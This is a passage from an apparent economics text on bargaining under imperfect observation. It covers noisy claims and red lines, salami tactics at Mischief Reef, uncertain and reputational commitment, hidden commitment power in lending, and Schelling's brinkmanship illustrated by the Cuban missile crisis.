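One weakness of this equilibrium is that the responder has no reason to use the right cutoff, since he gets zero either way. Wolitzky replies that a small change to the game would give him one. For example, a regulator deciding whether to close a factory might use its first month of pollution mainly to predict its later pollution, but also care slightly about that first reading for its own sake. He would then strictly prefer to act on the signal, and the game would have a single equilibrium close to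 the one in the table.

Wolitzky acknowledges that a different small change to the game gives a different result. If random feelings unrelated to the claim also affect how much the responder likes accepting, then in the only pure-strategy equilibrium the claimant takes the maximum, and the responder accepts only when those feelings outweigh the damage. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the least conflict possible in any equilibrium of the original game, not as a forecast.

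### Why saying "my claim is small" does not help

Suppose the claimant can describe her claim after making it. If some description made the responder more willing to accept, she would use it however much she had claimed. The responder therefore learns nothing from her description, and Wolitzky proves that allowing descriptions does not change the equilibria.

A payment that the responder can see may prevent conflict where words fail, but only if it leaves him with at least 0 even when she has secretly taken as much as she can. Suppose she can take at most 1.3 and openly pays him 0.3. In the worst case he is left with 1 − 1.3 + 0.3 = 0, so he can accept after every signal and nobody has to fight. If she can pay only 0.2, her net take could still be 1.1, which would leave him with −0.1, and the original problem returns.

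### The advantage of being seen clearly and seeing poorly

How clearly the responder sees claims starts to affect his own payoff once he can answer a claim with one of his own. Wolitzky studies this with a version of Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, in which two players take turns making demands until one accepts, and delay reduces the value of what they are dividing. The game can have several equilibria, but in both the best and the worst of the kind Wolitzky studies, a player does better when the other side sees her demands more clearly and when she sees theirs less clearly.

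A simpler game in which demands sometimes get lost gives the intuition. Suppose each round of delay reduces the pie's value by a tenth. The first player gets 0.53 of the pie if every demand arrives, but 0.76 if half of the second player's demands get lost and none of the first's do. The second player settles for less because his counterdemand may never arrive, which reduces what he gains by refusing.

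Wolitzky gives the example of a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive. The firm can make clear offers, while its bargaining partners know that the executive will pay little attention to theirs. This inattention helps the firm only if the partners know about it, as with Schelling's bargainer who is out of reach.

When both sides see poorly, they often fail to agree or agree late. With a standard deviation of 1, the responder accepts 38% of the time in the one-shot game. If the players take turns and lose a tenth of the pie with each round of delay, each demand has less than a 10% chance of acceptance. A refusal then only delays the claimant, so the responder has to refuse more often to keep the claimant's demands down.

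### Red lines that both sides can see

A responder who faces the same claimant repeatedly can try to commit to a red line, a limit beyond which he will fight. He is now the committer, and the claimant is the opponent.

Schelling described how troops could make a red line believable by acting as a "trip wire" or "plate glass window". The roughly 12,000 Allied soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it impossible for the fighting to end there. They also occupied a precisely defined area. The Western commitment to Berlin as a whole was vaguer, and when the Wall went up, Western governments could interpret that commitment as not requiring force.

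In Wolitzky's repeated game, the players divide a new pie each period. Suppose both see the same noisy signal of the claim. The claimant takes less than the whole pie, and the responder accepts if the signal is below his line and fights if it is above. Peace may break down permanently after a fight, and it certainly does if he ever accepts a signal above the line. Wolitzky proves that such a line can hold the claimant to any chosen share with little loss from conflict, provided the players are patient enough and very high signals are strong evidence of a large claim, as they are with normally distributed noise.

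For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and each period counts for 5% less than the one before. The responder draws his line at 0.75, and each fight has a 59% chance of ending the peace for good. The claimant does best by taking half the pie.

Even so, the signal exceeds 0.75 in about six periods out of 1,000. The responder knows that she has taken only half and that the signal is a fluke. He would rather accept and collect his half, but he fights because both players would treat his acceptance as the end of the red line, and he would then lose his half in every later period.

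The threat to future periods keeps these fights rare. If he fought only in the period of the bad signal and then carried on as before, he would have to fight in 10% of periods to hold her to half the pie. Holding her to a tenth would take fights in 62% of periods, because she loses little from a fight when her share is that small.

### Signals that only the responder sees

If the signal is private, no one else can tell when a responder accepts after a bad one. In the example, he could see a signal of 0.8, reason that she has taken only half, and accept without her learning that he had ignored his red line. He would do this after every bad signal, so she could safely take more.

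Wolitzky proves that deterrence fails for a large class of strategies. In this class, the claimant's choice depends only on the public record of when the responder accepted or fought, and the responder's choice depends only on that record and his current private signal. The record may also include the results of a public lottery. In any equilibrium of this class, at every point the claimant takes the whole pie, the responder fights whatever he sees, or both. With private signals, patient players can still make fights as rare as they like, but only if the claimant takes everything and leaves the responder with nothing.

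The result does not cover a responder who remembers his earlier private signals. He might accept a claim of half in one period and then, when she takes everything in the next, fight more readily if the earlier signal was bad. Wolitzky doubts this is realistic, because the arrangement breaks down if the responder cares even slightly about the signal for its own sake. Whether a more robust arrangement exists is an open question.

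Companies and governments often conceal that hackers have broken into their systems, which spares them a difficult decision about how to respond. Wolitzky argues that committing to publish such information could help them deter attacks. A player who relies on a red line needs a signal that both sides can see, although seeing the other side poorly can benefit a player who makes counterdemands.

### Salami tactics and irreversible conflict

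Salami tactics are encroachments made in steps too small to provoke a response. Schelling compared them to the behavior of a child who is told to stay out of the water. The child puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. A state can probe a commitment in the same way, calling a trespass an accident if it meets resistance and enlarging it if it does not.

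Schelling suggested that a defender who cannot draw clear lines might benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting when he does not have to, like someone who places an occasional booby trap at random. Wolitzky's responder looks much like this defender to a claimant who cannot see his signals and so knows only that he sometimes fights.

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, compiled data on land grabs since 1918 and found that states gained territory far more often by fait accompli than by forcing another state to cede it. Two-thirds of the grabs targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. Altman concludes that grey areas make it easier to gain territory without provoking war.

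This need not contradict Wolitzky's finding that noise makes conflict more likely, because the two concern different kinds of uncertainty. In Altman's grey areas, it is unclear whether a red line covers the territory, which gives a defender a reason not to fight, as when the Berlin Wall went up. In Wolitzky's one-shot game, the claimant knows which signals will lead to a fight, but the responder cannot see exactly what the claimant has taken.

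Wolitzky also models salami tactics, using versions of the repeated game in which claims can only grow, fights can never end, or both. The conclusions about shared and private signals still hold. But if fighting is irreversible, the probability that peace has survived falls towards zero over time in every equilibrium. Otherwise, war would eventually become very unlikely, and the claimant could take the maximum in every later period with little risk. The responder would then be better off fighting.

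The decline can be slow. With the same noise and patience as before, a line at 0.75 can keep the claimant from taking more than half if each signal above it has a 65% chance of starting a permanent war. Even though she never takes more than half, the risk of war is about 0.4% per period, which gives a 50% chance of war within about 173 periods.

### Mischief Reef

In the mid-1990s China built a platform on stilts at Mischief Reef in the South China Sea, 217 km from the Philippine island of Palawan. It told the Philippine government that this was a fishermen's shelter, according to Quartz's *Mischief Reef*. A former Philippine official, quoted in the Inquirer's *Mischievous China makes more mischief*, recalled that Beijing at first denied knowing about the structures, then offered the shelter explanation after newspapers published photographs. In late 1998 a Philippine reconnaissance flight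 found China replacing the small wooden structures with two concrete, fort-like ones, which China still called fishermen's shelters, according to Time's *Reef Wars*.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) records modest construction in the Spratly Islands by China, the Philippines and other states over two decades. From the end of 2013, however, China created about 12.8 million square metres of land on seven reefs there, including Mischief Reef. In April 2015 a Chinese spokesperson said the works would provide shelters, navigation aids and other services, and would also meet defence needs, WUTC (2015) reported. Satellite images later showed an airstrip and signs that China would install large anti-aircraft guns, according to WBUR's *In South China Sea Islands, Anti-Aircraft and Radar Systems Emerge*.

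China had used the word "shelter" for both a platform on stilts and a concrete fort, so the description gave the Philippines little information about how much China was claiming, which fits Wolitzky's result about cheap talk. The newspaper photographs were closer to a shared signal, since each government knew the other had seen them, but they did not deter further building. The Philippines lodged a diplomatic protest, whereas a red line in the model requires a willingness to fight. It may have held back more because of the likely result of a fight than because it was unsure what China had built.

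The fortified reef is now easy to see, but some of the activity around it is still hard to see. Chinese militia ships concentrated at Mischief and Whitsun reefs in 2025, according to *All Together Now*, a report by AMTI, a maritime monitoring group in Washington. Automatic ship-tracking systems cannot reliably detect most of these ships, so AMTI uses satellite images.

### Deception and hidden limits

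A claimant in Wolitzky's game would want the responder to see her claim clearly, whereas China first denied knowing about the structures on Mischief Reef. Deception cannot succeed in the model, because in equilibrium the responder correctly expects the size of the claim even though he cannot see it. A real government can misjudge what its rival is trying to take, which gives the rival a reason to hide it.

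The model also fixes the amount of noise, so neither player can deliberately obscure a claim, pay for clearer information or provide convincing proof. Wolitzky notes that in a related model by Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, the responder must pay for any information. If the players ever agree in that model, he gets part of the pie on average, because he would not pay for information that could not benefit him. Wolitzky leaves open whether disputes with poorer monitoring actually lead to conflict more often.

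Finally, Wolitzky's claimant knows exactly how much the responder can lose before he would rather fight. In *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, the proposer does not know what the receiver would get by leaving. The receiver's willingness to accept also varies slightly for reasons the proposer cannot fully observe. Offers may then get worse over time until the receiver leaves.

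## When the demand is seen but the cost of retreat is hidden

A responder announces that she will accept no less than 0.6 of a pie worth 1. The proposer hears her but does not know what she would lose by backing down. With probability q she would lose 0.6, just enough to make the demand binding. Otherwise she would lose nothing and is bluffing. He can make one offer, and if she refuses it, both get nothing.

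If he offers 0.6, she accepts whether or not she is bluffing, and he keeps 0.4. If he offers almost nothing, a bluffer accepts and he keeps nearly 1, but a responder with the retreat cost refuses. The low offer therefore earns him about 1 − q on average, where q is the probability that she has the retreat cost, so he should concede only if q is at least 0.6. An offer in between gains him nothing, because a responder with the retreat cost still refuses and a bluffer would have accepted less.

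The same comparison applies to smaller demands. Meeting a demand of d leaves the proposer with 1 − d, so he meets it only if q, the probability he assigns to the responder having the retreat cost, is at least d. If he thinks that probability is 30%, she can count on getting at most 0.3, although her true cost might let her hold out for twice as much. Because the cost is hidden, the proposer's belief can limit her to a smaller demand than the cost alone would allow if both sides knew it.

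The proposer learns nothing from the demand itself, because bluffers copy it. Suppose he believes the probability q that the responder has a real retreat cost is 0.7, and every responder with such a cost demands 0.6. A bluffer who demanded 0.5 would reveal herself and get almost nothing, but if she demands 0.6, she gets it. She risks nothing by doing so, because she can drop the demand without penalty if it fails. All the bluffers therefore demand 0.6, and the proposer's estimate stays at 0.7.

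If q were 0.5, bluffers would still copy the demand, but the proposer would offer almost nothing. Half the time the responder would refuse and the pie would be lost. A truly committed responder would get nothing for her commitment, because too many bluffers could make the same announcement.

### When both sides try to bind themselves

Impasse becomes harder to avoid when both sides make demands before either knows how hard it will be to back down. For example, a union leader and an employer may both take a public stand and find out only later how angrily their supporters would react to a retreat. Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this problem in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) reconstructs his main result in a simpler game.

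Two players state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns her own retreat cost, which is larger than the pie with probability q and otherwise zero. Each then either sticks to her demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves her. If both accept, they split the difference between their demands. Crawford used only two possible costs because a continuous range made the model intractable.

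When q is 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which both players demand 0.6 and back down only if retreat turns out to be free.

| Who has a high retreat cost | Probability | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only A | 16% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Only B | 16% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 4% | 0 | 0 |

Each player averages 0.48, so both would do better by agreeing on half each, but that agreement is not stable. If B demands 0.5 and A raises her demand to 0.6, she gains 0.1 when only she has a high retreat cost, and 0.05 when neither does, because the midpoint moves in her favour. She loses her half only in the 4% of cases where both costs are high, so her average rises from 0.5 to 0.528.

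In general, each player demands (1 + q)/2 in this equilibrium, and they reach an impasse with probability q². Dutta proves that every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse when q is below one half. The risk arises because commitments will probably fail, so each side expects the other to be free to retreat. When q is above one half, an equal split can be an equilibrium, since a player who asks for more is likely to meet an opponent who cannot give way.

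The bad equilibrium remains possible even then. If q is 0.9, both players may demand 0.95 of the pie and lose it 81% of the time. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because a player who gave in at the start would get only the 0.05 the other left her, while holding out gets her 0.095 on average.

In 2008 the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen removed the player's choice of whether to retreat. In their model, as Dutta describes it, a player who attempts a commitment must later either stick to it or back down, with fixed probabilities. A demand for the whole pie is then as likely to hold as a demand for 0.6 of it, so nobody has a reason to be moderate. Suppose each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and the players split the pie equally if neither ends up committed. The table gives A's average payoff first.

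| | B makes no attempt | B demands everything |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no attempt | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| A demands everything | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.48, 0.48 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that public demands can create, and it arises for any chance of success below 100%. If one side's commitment is certain to hold, the other gains nothing by attempting its own and may as well give way. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* draws the same contrast and finds that when players can attempt commitments only before the talks, and those attempts may fail, it may be unavoidable that both sides try to commit to incompatible positions.

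Incompatible commitments need not lead to a permanent impasse. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's later model, *Tough negotiations* (2014), the players start with incompatible commitments that last for a random time. They agree as soon as one commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the agreement.

The number of people who must agree also matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can declare in advance that they will vote against any proposal giving them less than some minimum. Each declaration binds only with some probability. If the group needs unanimity, a wasteful equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. The proposer can leave out a member who asks for too much, so a member who makes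 a tough declaration may lose his share.

### Weak commitments that still move the price

On 15 May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance that his government would back down on pensions and labour law in its talks with creditors. On 13 July he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of his red lines in return for an €86 billion rescue. Most observers had expected him to retreat. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, asks why anyone would announce a position that hardly anybody expects them to keep.

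In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and may try to commit to it. Each sees that the other has tried, but not whether the attempt worked, and attempts rarely work. If the seller asks for more than the buyer has offered, each can insist on his price or compromise, but a successful commitment forces him to insist. If both compromise, they settle on a price between the two proposals.

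Suppose a buyer and seller would both accept any price between 0 and 1, and each one's attempt to commit succeeds 5% of the time. The formula in Dutta's version of Crawford's game gives an asking price of 0.525 and an offer of 0.475. They settle at 0.5 about nine times in ten and fail to trade about once in 400 times. Each side needs its announcement, even though it looks pointless, to keep the midpoint from moving in the other's favour.

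When one side's attempts to commit are likelier to bind than the other's, Tatur shows that the price approaches a weighted version of Nash's bargaining solution as both probabilities shrink towards zero. The weights depend on the ratio of the probabilities. If both sides care only about money and are equally good at haggling, a seller whose attempts bind 3% of the time gets about three quarters of the gains from trading with a buyer whose attempts bind 1% of the time. A player who is not bound decides whether to compromise by comparing the risk that the other cannot move with the gain from insisting. Both are small, so their ratio matters even when attempts rarely bind.

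In Crawford's original model, two players who both back down receive a division that does not depend on what they demanded. When commitments rarely bind, players nearly always end up with that division, so their opening demands hardly affect the outcome. Tatur's result therefore depends on assuming that negotiators settle somewhere between their opening demands.

In wage talks, each side can often see the other's demand but not what it would cost the other to retreat. In 2015 the German union IG Metall asked for a rise of 5.5% in Baden-Württemberg, the employers offered 2.2%, and they settled on 3.4%. But in the model, opening proposals are close together when commitments rarely bind, and these were far apart. The Greek case is no stronger evidence, because nobody knows what terms Tsipras would have got without his red lines.

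### When a larger demand is easier to resist

Impasse in these models depends on retreat costs being either zero or prohibitive. Dutta lets them take any value in between and assumes that both sides learn them, with slight errors, after making their demands. He gives the example of Anna Hazare, an Indian campaigner who clashed with the government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew at first which side the public would take. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare would lose far more support by retreating than the government would, and the government eventually backed down.

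Suppose A demands 0.7, B demands 0.6, and both will face the same retreat cost. Before that cost is subtracted, retreating would give A the 0.4 that B's demand leaves her, and would give B only 0.3. If the cost turns out to be 0.5, neither gains by retreating. If it is 0.35, only A gains, so she retreats. If it is 0.1, either of them could gain by retreating, and without further assumptions the theory does not determine which one will retreat.

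The slight errors in the two sides' estimates of the cost determine who retreats. Suppose A estimates the cost at just under 0.3. She can't rule out that B's estimate is just above 0.3, in which case he will certainly stick, so she gives way. B can work this out, so he also sticks at slightly lower estimates. The same reasoning applies at each lower estimate, down to a cost of zero, so A, who made the larger demand, always retreats.

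In Dutta's model, unlike Ellingsen and Miettinen's, a greedy demand strengthens the opponent's commitment, as it does when retreat costs are known. Each player therefore wants to ask for a little less than the other, and this undercutting rules out incompatible demands. Dutta proves that players who face the same uncertain cost and do not choose their demands at random never reach an impasse.

If the two sides' costs are independent, the result also requires high costs to be at least as likely as they would be under a uniform distribution from zero to some maximum above 1. In a numerical example from Dutta where this fails, retreat costs average about 0.12, both players demand 0.5985, and impasse is possible.

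An impasse occurs only when both players' retreat costs exceed 0.4015, which happens in about one in 100,000 negotiations under the example's distribution. Nearly all the waste comes from the player who backs down, whose retreat cost averages about 0.08. When retreat costs are usually low, incompatible demands mostly end with one player backing down and bearing a modest cost.

### Stubbornness over time

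A one-shot bluff works only if the opponent already thinks the commitment is probably real. If bargaining can continue, a much weaker suspicion is enough, because a bargainer who keeps refusing gives the opponent some evidence that he is committed. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) presents the standard model. Each player has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning he always demands the same share and never accepts less. Otherwise he is flexible but can imitate a stubborn player.

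Suppose A and B both demand 0.6, and each discounts the future at a rate of 0.1 per period. Either can concede at any moment and take 0.4. If B waits instead, the delay costs him 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per period. If A concedes while he is waiting, he gets 0.6 and gains 0.2. He is indifferent between waiting and conceding if A concedes at a rate of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 per period, which means a chance of about 2% in each tenth of a period. In general,

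A's concession rate = r(B) × (1 − a(A)) / (a(A) + a(B) − 1),

where r(B) is B's discount rate and a(A) and a(B) are the two demands. B's rate follows by exchanging the letters.

In equilibrium, each player concedes at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. B would have no reason to wait if A were sure to hold out for another five periods, and he would never concede first if she were sure to concede right away.

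Only flexible players concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely they are to be stubborn. If each player starts with a 5% chance of being stubborn, that probability rises to about 14% after five periods and 37% after ten. It reaches 100% after −ln(0.05)/0.2, or about 15 periods. By then every flexible player has conceded, so if both players are still holding out, they will never agree.

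Both players must become certain at the same moment that the other is committed. If B became certain about A first, a flexible B would concede at once, since he could no longer hope that she would. But a flexible A would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand to wait for his concession. That would break the pattern of concessions that had kept B indifferent between conceding and waiting. Only one equilibrium has both players becoming certain at the same moment.

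Most standoffs end long before the limit. Half end within two periods, and only one in 400 never ends. Even so, a flexible player averages 0.4, the same as she would get by conceding at the start, so delay uses up the entire 0.2 in dispute.

A reputation for stubbornness helps the side that has more of it. Suppose A still has a 5% chance of being stubborn and B has a 1% chance. If both concede at the same rate, B needs 23 periods to convince A completely that it is stubborn, while A needs 15 to convince B. B must make up the difference by conceding at the start with probability 80%. A's average payoff is then 0.56, and a flexible B's is 0.4. In the one-shot game, a 5% chance of having a real retreat cost would have gained A almost nothing.

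A player who demands more builds a reputation more slowly. If A demands 0.6 and B demands 0.5, the formula gives concession rates of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so A falls behind. She must concede at the start with a probability of 45% if each player has a 5% chance of being stubborn, 75% if the chance is one in a thousand, and 94% if it is one in a million. When stubbornness is rarer, a reputation takes longer to build, so a slower rate matters more.

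This pushes both players towards moderate demands. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as stubborn players become rare, as long as those players might hold to a wide enough range of demands. The players then divide the pie in inverse proportion to their discount rates, so a player with a rate of 0.05 gets two thirds against one with a rate of 0.1.

Tatur contrasts his model with a reputational model in which players choose their own demands. In the reputational model, being three times as likely to be stubborn makes no difference to the division once stubbornness is rare enough. Reputation grows exponentially, so a threefold advantage saves only a fixed amount of time, which matters less as the bargaining gets longer. In Tatur's model, players compromise or insist only once, and a threefold advantage keeps its full effect.

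*Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) shows that delay can persist if the seller's production cost is private, as well as whether he is stubborn. Suppose the object is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the seller either 0.1 or 0.7 to make, and the buyer offers 0.5. A seller with a cost of 0.7 would lose money by accepting, so he can hold out without a reputation for stubbornness, and he demands the whole surplus. A seller with a cost of 0.1 would like to copy him, but in equilibrium a long wait after the larger demand makes copying unattractive. This wait doesn't vanish as stubbornness becomes rare, but it occurs only if the two possible costs are far enough apart and the low one is likely enough.

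In laboratory experiments published in 2015, Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Steven Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's model by introducing bargainers who held to fixed demands. Many participants imitated those demands, as the theory predicts. But they made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and held out longer before agreeing.

By contrast, the players who could commit openly in Chlaß and Miettinen's Jena experiment wasted almost nothing in the late rounds. The two games differ too much to compare directly, but the contrast fits the theory, because a player who can see that an opponent cannot retreat has no reason to wait for a retreat.

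### Hidden power to keep a promise

Imitation undermines promises more. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a party who offers a contract and may later break it. This party has commitment power if it would lose a lot by breaking the contract, but only it knows how much it would lose.

Li's main example is a borrower who offers an investor an interest rate r. If the investor lends an amount i, the borrower's project returns 2i and she owes i + ri. If she defaults, a court gives her endowment to the investor. She therefore repays only if the debt is no larger than the endowment. Lending costs the investor i + i²/2, so if he is sure of repayment, he lends i = r.

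A borrower known to have an endowment of 0.75 offers a rate of 0.5 and receives a loan of 0.5. She owes 0.75, which equals her endowment, so she can credibly promise to repay, and she earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If her endowment is known to be 0.24, the highest rate she can credibly offer is 0.2. She borrows 0.2, owes 0.24 and earns 0.16.

Suppose the investor cannot tell which borrower he faces. If he trusted any offer of 0.5, the borrower with the small endowment would make it too, borrow 0.5, default and earn 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. In the equilibrium that Li selects, both borrowers offer 0.2 and earn 0.16. The larger endowment earns its owner nothing extra, even if 99% of borrowers have it.

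That seems too pessimistic, because an investor who knew that most borrowers were sound might accept a few defaults. If 90% of borrowers have the large endowment and everyone offers a rate of 0.5, the investor does best to lend 0.35. Sound borrowers repay and earn 0.175, while weak borrowers default and earn 0.46. Both types do better than 0.16, and the investor does better than by lending 0.2 at the lower rate.

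Li rules this arrangement out by asking what the investor should infer from an unexpected offer. Suppose a borrower offers a rate just under 0.35. If the investor took her for a sound borrower, he would lend just under 0.35. A sound borrower would then earn about 0.23 instead of 0.175, because she would get almost the same loan at a much lower rate. A weak borrower would lose slightly from the smaller loan, and the lower rate wouldn't help her because she is going to default. Only a sound borrower could gain from this offer, so the investor should infer that the borrower is sound.

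Sound borrowers would therefore abandon the rate of 0.5. Weak borrowers would follow them to the lower rate, because staying at 0.5 would now reveal that they are weak, so the lower rate can't last either. The only offer left is one that even the weakest borrower would honour.

This inference relies on the Intuitive Criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced in 1987. Under this rule, a player who sees an unexpected move disregards anyone who could not have gained by making it. Li proves that under this rule and some conditions on payoffs, everyone earns what the party with the least commitment power would earn if her weakness were known. A version of the result also covers government agencies that face a penalty for breaking a promise to pay suppliers.

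Here the Intuitive Criterion selects the equilibrium that every borrower likes least, although theorists regard it as a mild requirement. Without it, many equilibria with some defaults remain possible. It also requires difficult reasoning from the investor, who has to work out which borrowers could have gained from an offer he never expected to see. Bagwell's argument about noisy commitments relied on similarly strict reasoning, and the students who played his game in Berlin did not behave as he predicted. Li's result is a theorem about a model, so investors in a laboratory might well go on lending at 0.5.

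If the result holds, better information helps a borrower only when it rules out the weakest borrowers. A rating that guaranteed an endowment of at least 0.5 would let her offer a rate of about 0.37 and earn 0.23. News that sound borrowers had become more common would not help her. Li concludes that a borrower with a credit rating should get the terms that suit the weakest borrower in the same rating band.

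### Why hidden threats can still pay

Li's theorem does not carry over to the responder who demands 0.6. If the proposer thinks that her retreat cost is real with probability 0.7, he gives her 0.6. Even the weakest responder gets this share, though she would get almost nothing if he could identify her. Hidden commitment power is therefore valuable here, and its value depends on how common that power is among responders.

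A bluffer and a responder with a real retreat cost want the same thing from the proposer. Both collect in full whatever share he grants, and they behave differently only if he refuses. The responder with the real cost therefore has no alternative demand that would attract her and put off a bluffer. For sound borrowers, such an offer does exist, because they pay the interest and defaulters don't. So the inference that breaks up a contract shared by both kinds of borrower doesn't apply when both kinds of responder make the same demand.

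A proposer also differs from an investor in wanting the other side to be free to retreat. If he is unsure whether the responder is bound, he concedes more than he would to a known bluffer. An investor wants the borrower to be bound, so doubt makes him lend less.

Also unlike Li's borrowers, Abreu and Gul's stubborn players follow a fixed rule and never look for an offer that would distinguish them from their imitators. Their bargaining continues over time, so a flexible player who wants to pass for stubborn keeps losing from the delay. Li's borrower makes a single offer, and an imitator loses nothing until the debt falls due.

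Li's reasoning may still matter for the assurance that accompanies a threat. A government that gives up territory in return for a promise of peace has to move first, like the investor, and it may not know what the other side would lose by breaking the promise. If it sees even a small chance that the promise is worthless, it may offer much less than it would to a rival it could trust. Whether its concessions would fall to the worst case depends on whether the rival could propose terms that only a trustworthy government would want. Li's model assumes this is possible for contracts, but nobody has shown it for threats.

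## Brinkmanship and the risk the opponent perceives

If a government threatens a nuclear attack over a border dispute, a rival that can destroy it in return has little reason to believe the threat. What a leader would lose by backing down binds her in smaller disputes, but it adds little credibility here because she would lose far more in a nuclear war.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) proposed a way around this problem, the "threat that leaves something to chance". The committer does something that might cause the disaster through events she cannot fully control, rather than threatening to cause it on purpose. Suppose she wants the other person in a small boat to row. He won't believe her if she threatens to drown them both, but he has reason to worry if she rocks the boat, because it may tip over whether she wants it to or not.

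Brinkmanship means pressing an opponent by raising a risk that both sides share. Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where a climber may fall despite her best efforts and drag down the man roped to her. Governments can similarly lose control because of a false alarm, a panicking officer or a hurried decision that depends on who happened to be in the room. A limited war makes all of these more likely, which gave Schelling a further reason to think that outnumbered Western troops could deter a Soviet attack.

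The uncertainty has to come from something other than the committer's own preferences. If she says only that she may retaliate, the opponent will consider what she would want to do when the time came and probably conclude that she would do nothing. To raise the risk, she has to do something that leaves both sides less sure they can keep control, rather than just announce that the risk has gone from 2% to 7%.

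### The critical risk

Suppose the opponent gets 0 if he holds firm and nothing goes wrong, −1 if he yields and −10 if there is a disaster. If he thinks holding firm carries a risk r of disaster, he expects to get −10r on average by doing so. He yields when −10r is less than −1, that is, when r is above 1/10.

This threshold, his critical risk, equals his loss from yielding divided by his loss from disaster, both measured from what he gets by holding firm safely. If he would lose 20 in the disaster, his critical risk falls to 1/20. If he would lose 2 by yielding and 10 in the disaster, it rises to 1/5. Schelling sets the opponent's payoff at 0 for yielding, 1 for holding firm safely and −X for disaster, which makes the threshold 1/(1 + X). In the first example, X is 9.

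The committer could threaten certain disaster instead, but threats sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their size. Suppose she gets 1 if he yields, 0 if she makes no threat and −10 in a disaster, and there is a 10% chance that her message never reaches him. Threatening certain disaster earns her 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, so she would do better to make no threat. Threatening a risk just above 1/10 earns her about 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. Schelling assumes in his calculation that large and small threats are equally likely to fail, which is reasonable when the cause is a lost message. If opponents differ gradually in how much risk they will bear, a larger risk deters more of them, and she may want to threaten more than the minimum risk.

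Small risks matter even more in compellence, where the committer often has to start carrying out the threat before the opponent complies. Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel inside that might set off a war on any given day and would keep spinning until the Russians met his demands. He would tell them the odds and show them that he could not stop it. A box certain to go off on the first day would give them no time to comply. With a 1% risk each week, the total risk would take 11 weeks to pass 10%. An opponent who knew that the committer would not change her demands for that long should yield at the start.

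### When the real risk and the perceived risk differ

The opponent acts on the risk he perceives, but both sides face the actual risk. The table uses the payoffs above and assumes that the danger ends as soon as he yields.

| Real risk if he holds firm | Risk he perceives | What he does | Chance of disaster | Committer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Yields | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | Holds firm | 20% | −2 |
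| 0 | 0.2 | Yields | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.05 | Holds firm | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the opponent believes he will lose 0.5 on average by holding firm, but his actual average loss is 2. The committer wins no concession, and both sides face a one-in-five chance of disaster. In the third row, the committer wins the concession without any danger.

She would therefore like to fake the risk, and he knows it. Suppose some displays of danger carry a real risk of 0.2, the rest are staged, and he cannot tell them apart. His estimate of the risk exceeds 1/10 only if he thinks more than half are real. If he thinks fewer are, he holds firm against all of them, including the real ones. Bluffers can undermine a binding demand in the same way when the opponent cannot see what the bargainer would lose by retreating. This is why Schelling's definition of brinkmanship requires a "recognizable" risk of war.

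Schelling also argued that a crisis that ends peacefully does not discredit the threat, since a man who survives one turn of Russian roulette should not decide that the game is safe. This holds if the opponent knows that the risk is real. If he instead gives even odds that the 20% risk is real rather than staged, he perceives a risk of 10%, which is exactly his critical risk. After one crisis without a disaster, the probability that the risk was real falls from 50% to 44%, and the risk he perceives in a repetition falls to about 9%, so he will now hold firm.

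### The weapons American planners could not see

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba that could reach American cities. President Kennedy ordered a naval quarantine of the island while his commanders prepared air strikes and an invasion. The Soviet force also had about 100 smaller nuclear weapons for use against an invader. These included about 80 warheads for coastal cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets with a range of about 30 km, and six bombs for light aircraft.

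General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet troops in Cuba. In September the defence ministry in Moscow had drafted an order that would have let him use short-range nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded and he could not reach Moscow, but the minister never signed it. On 22 October his superiors told him to prepare to resist an invasion without nuclear weapons, and on 27 October they repeated that he needed their permission to use any. The weapons had no electronic locks, so only the crews' discipline prevented an unauthorised launch. Also on 27 October, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission.

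American reconnaissance aircraft photographed a Luna launcher on 25 October. The launcher could fire conventional or nuclear rockets, and American intelligence had not located any nuclear warheads in Cuba. Early in the crisis, it also estimated that there were around 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were about 42,000. The Soviets removed the short-range warheads that December without the Americans having learned of them.

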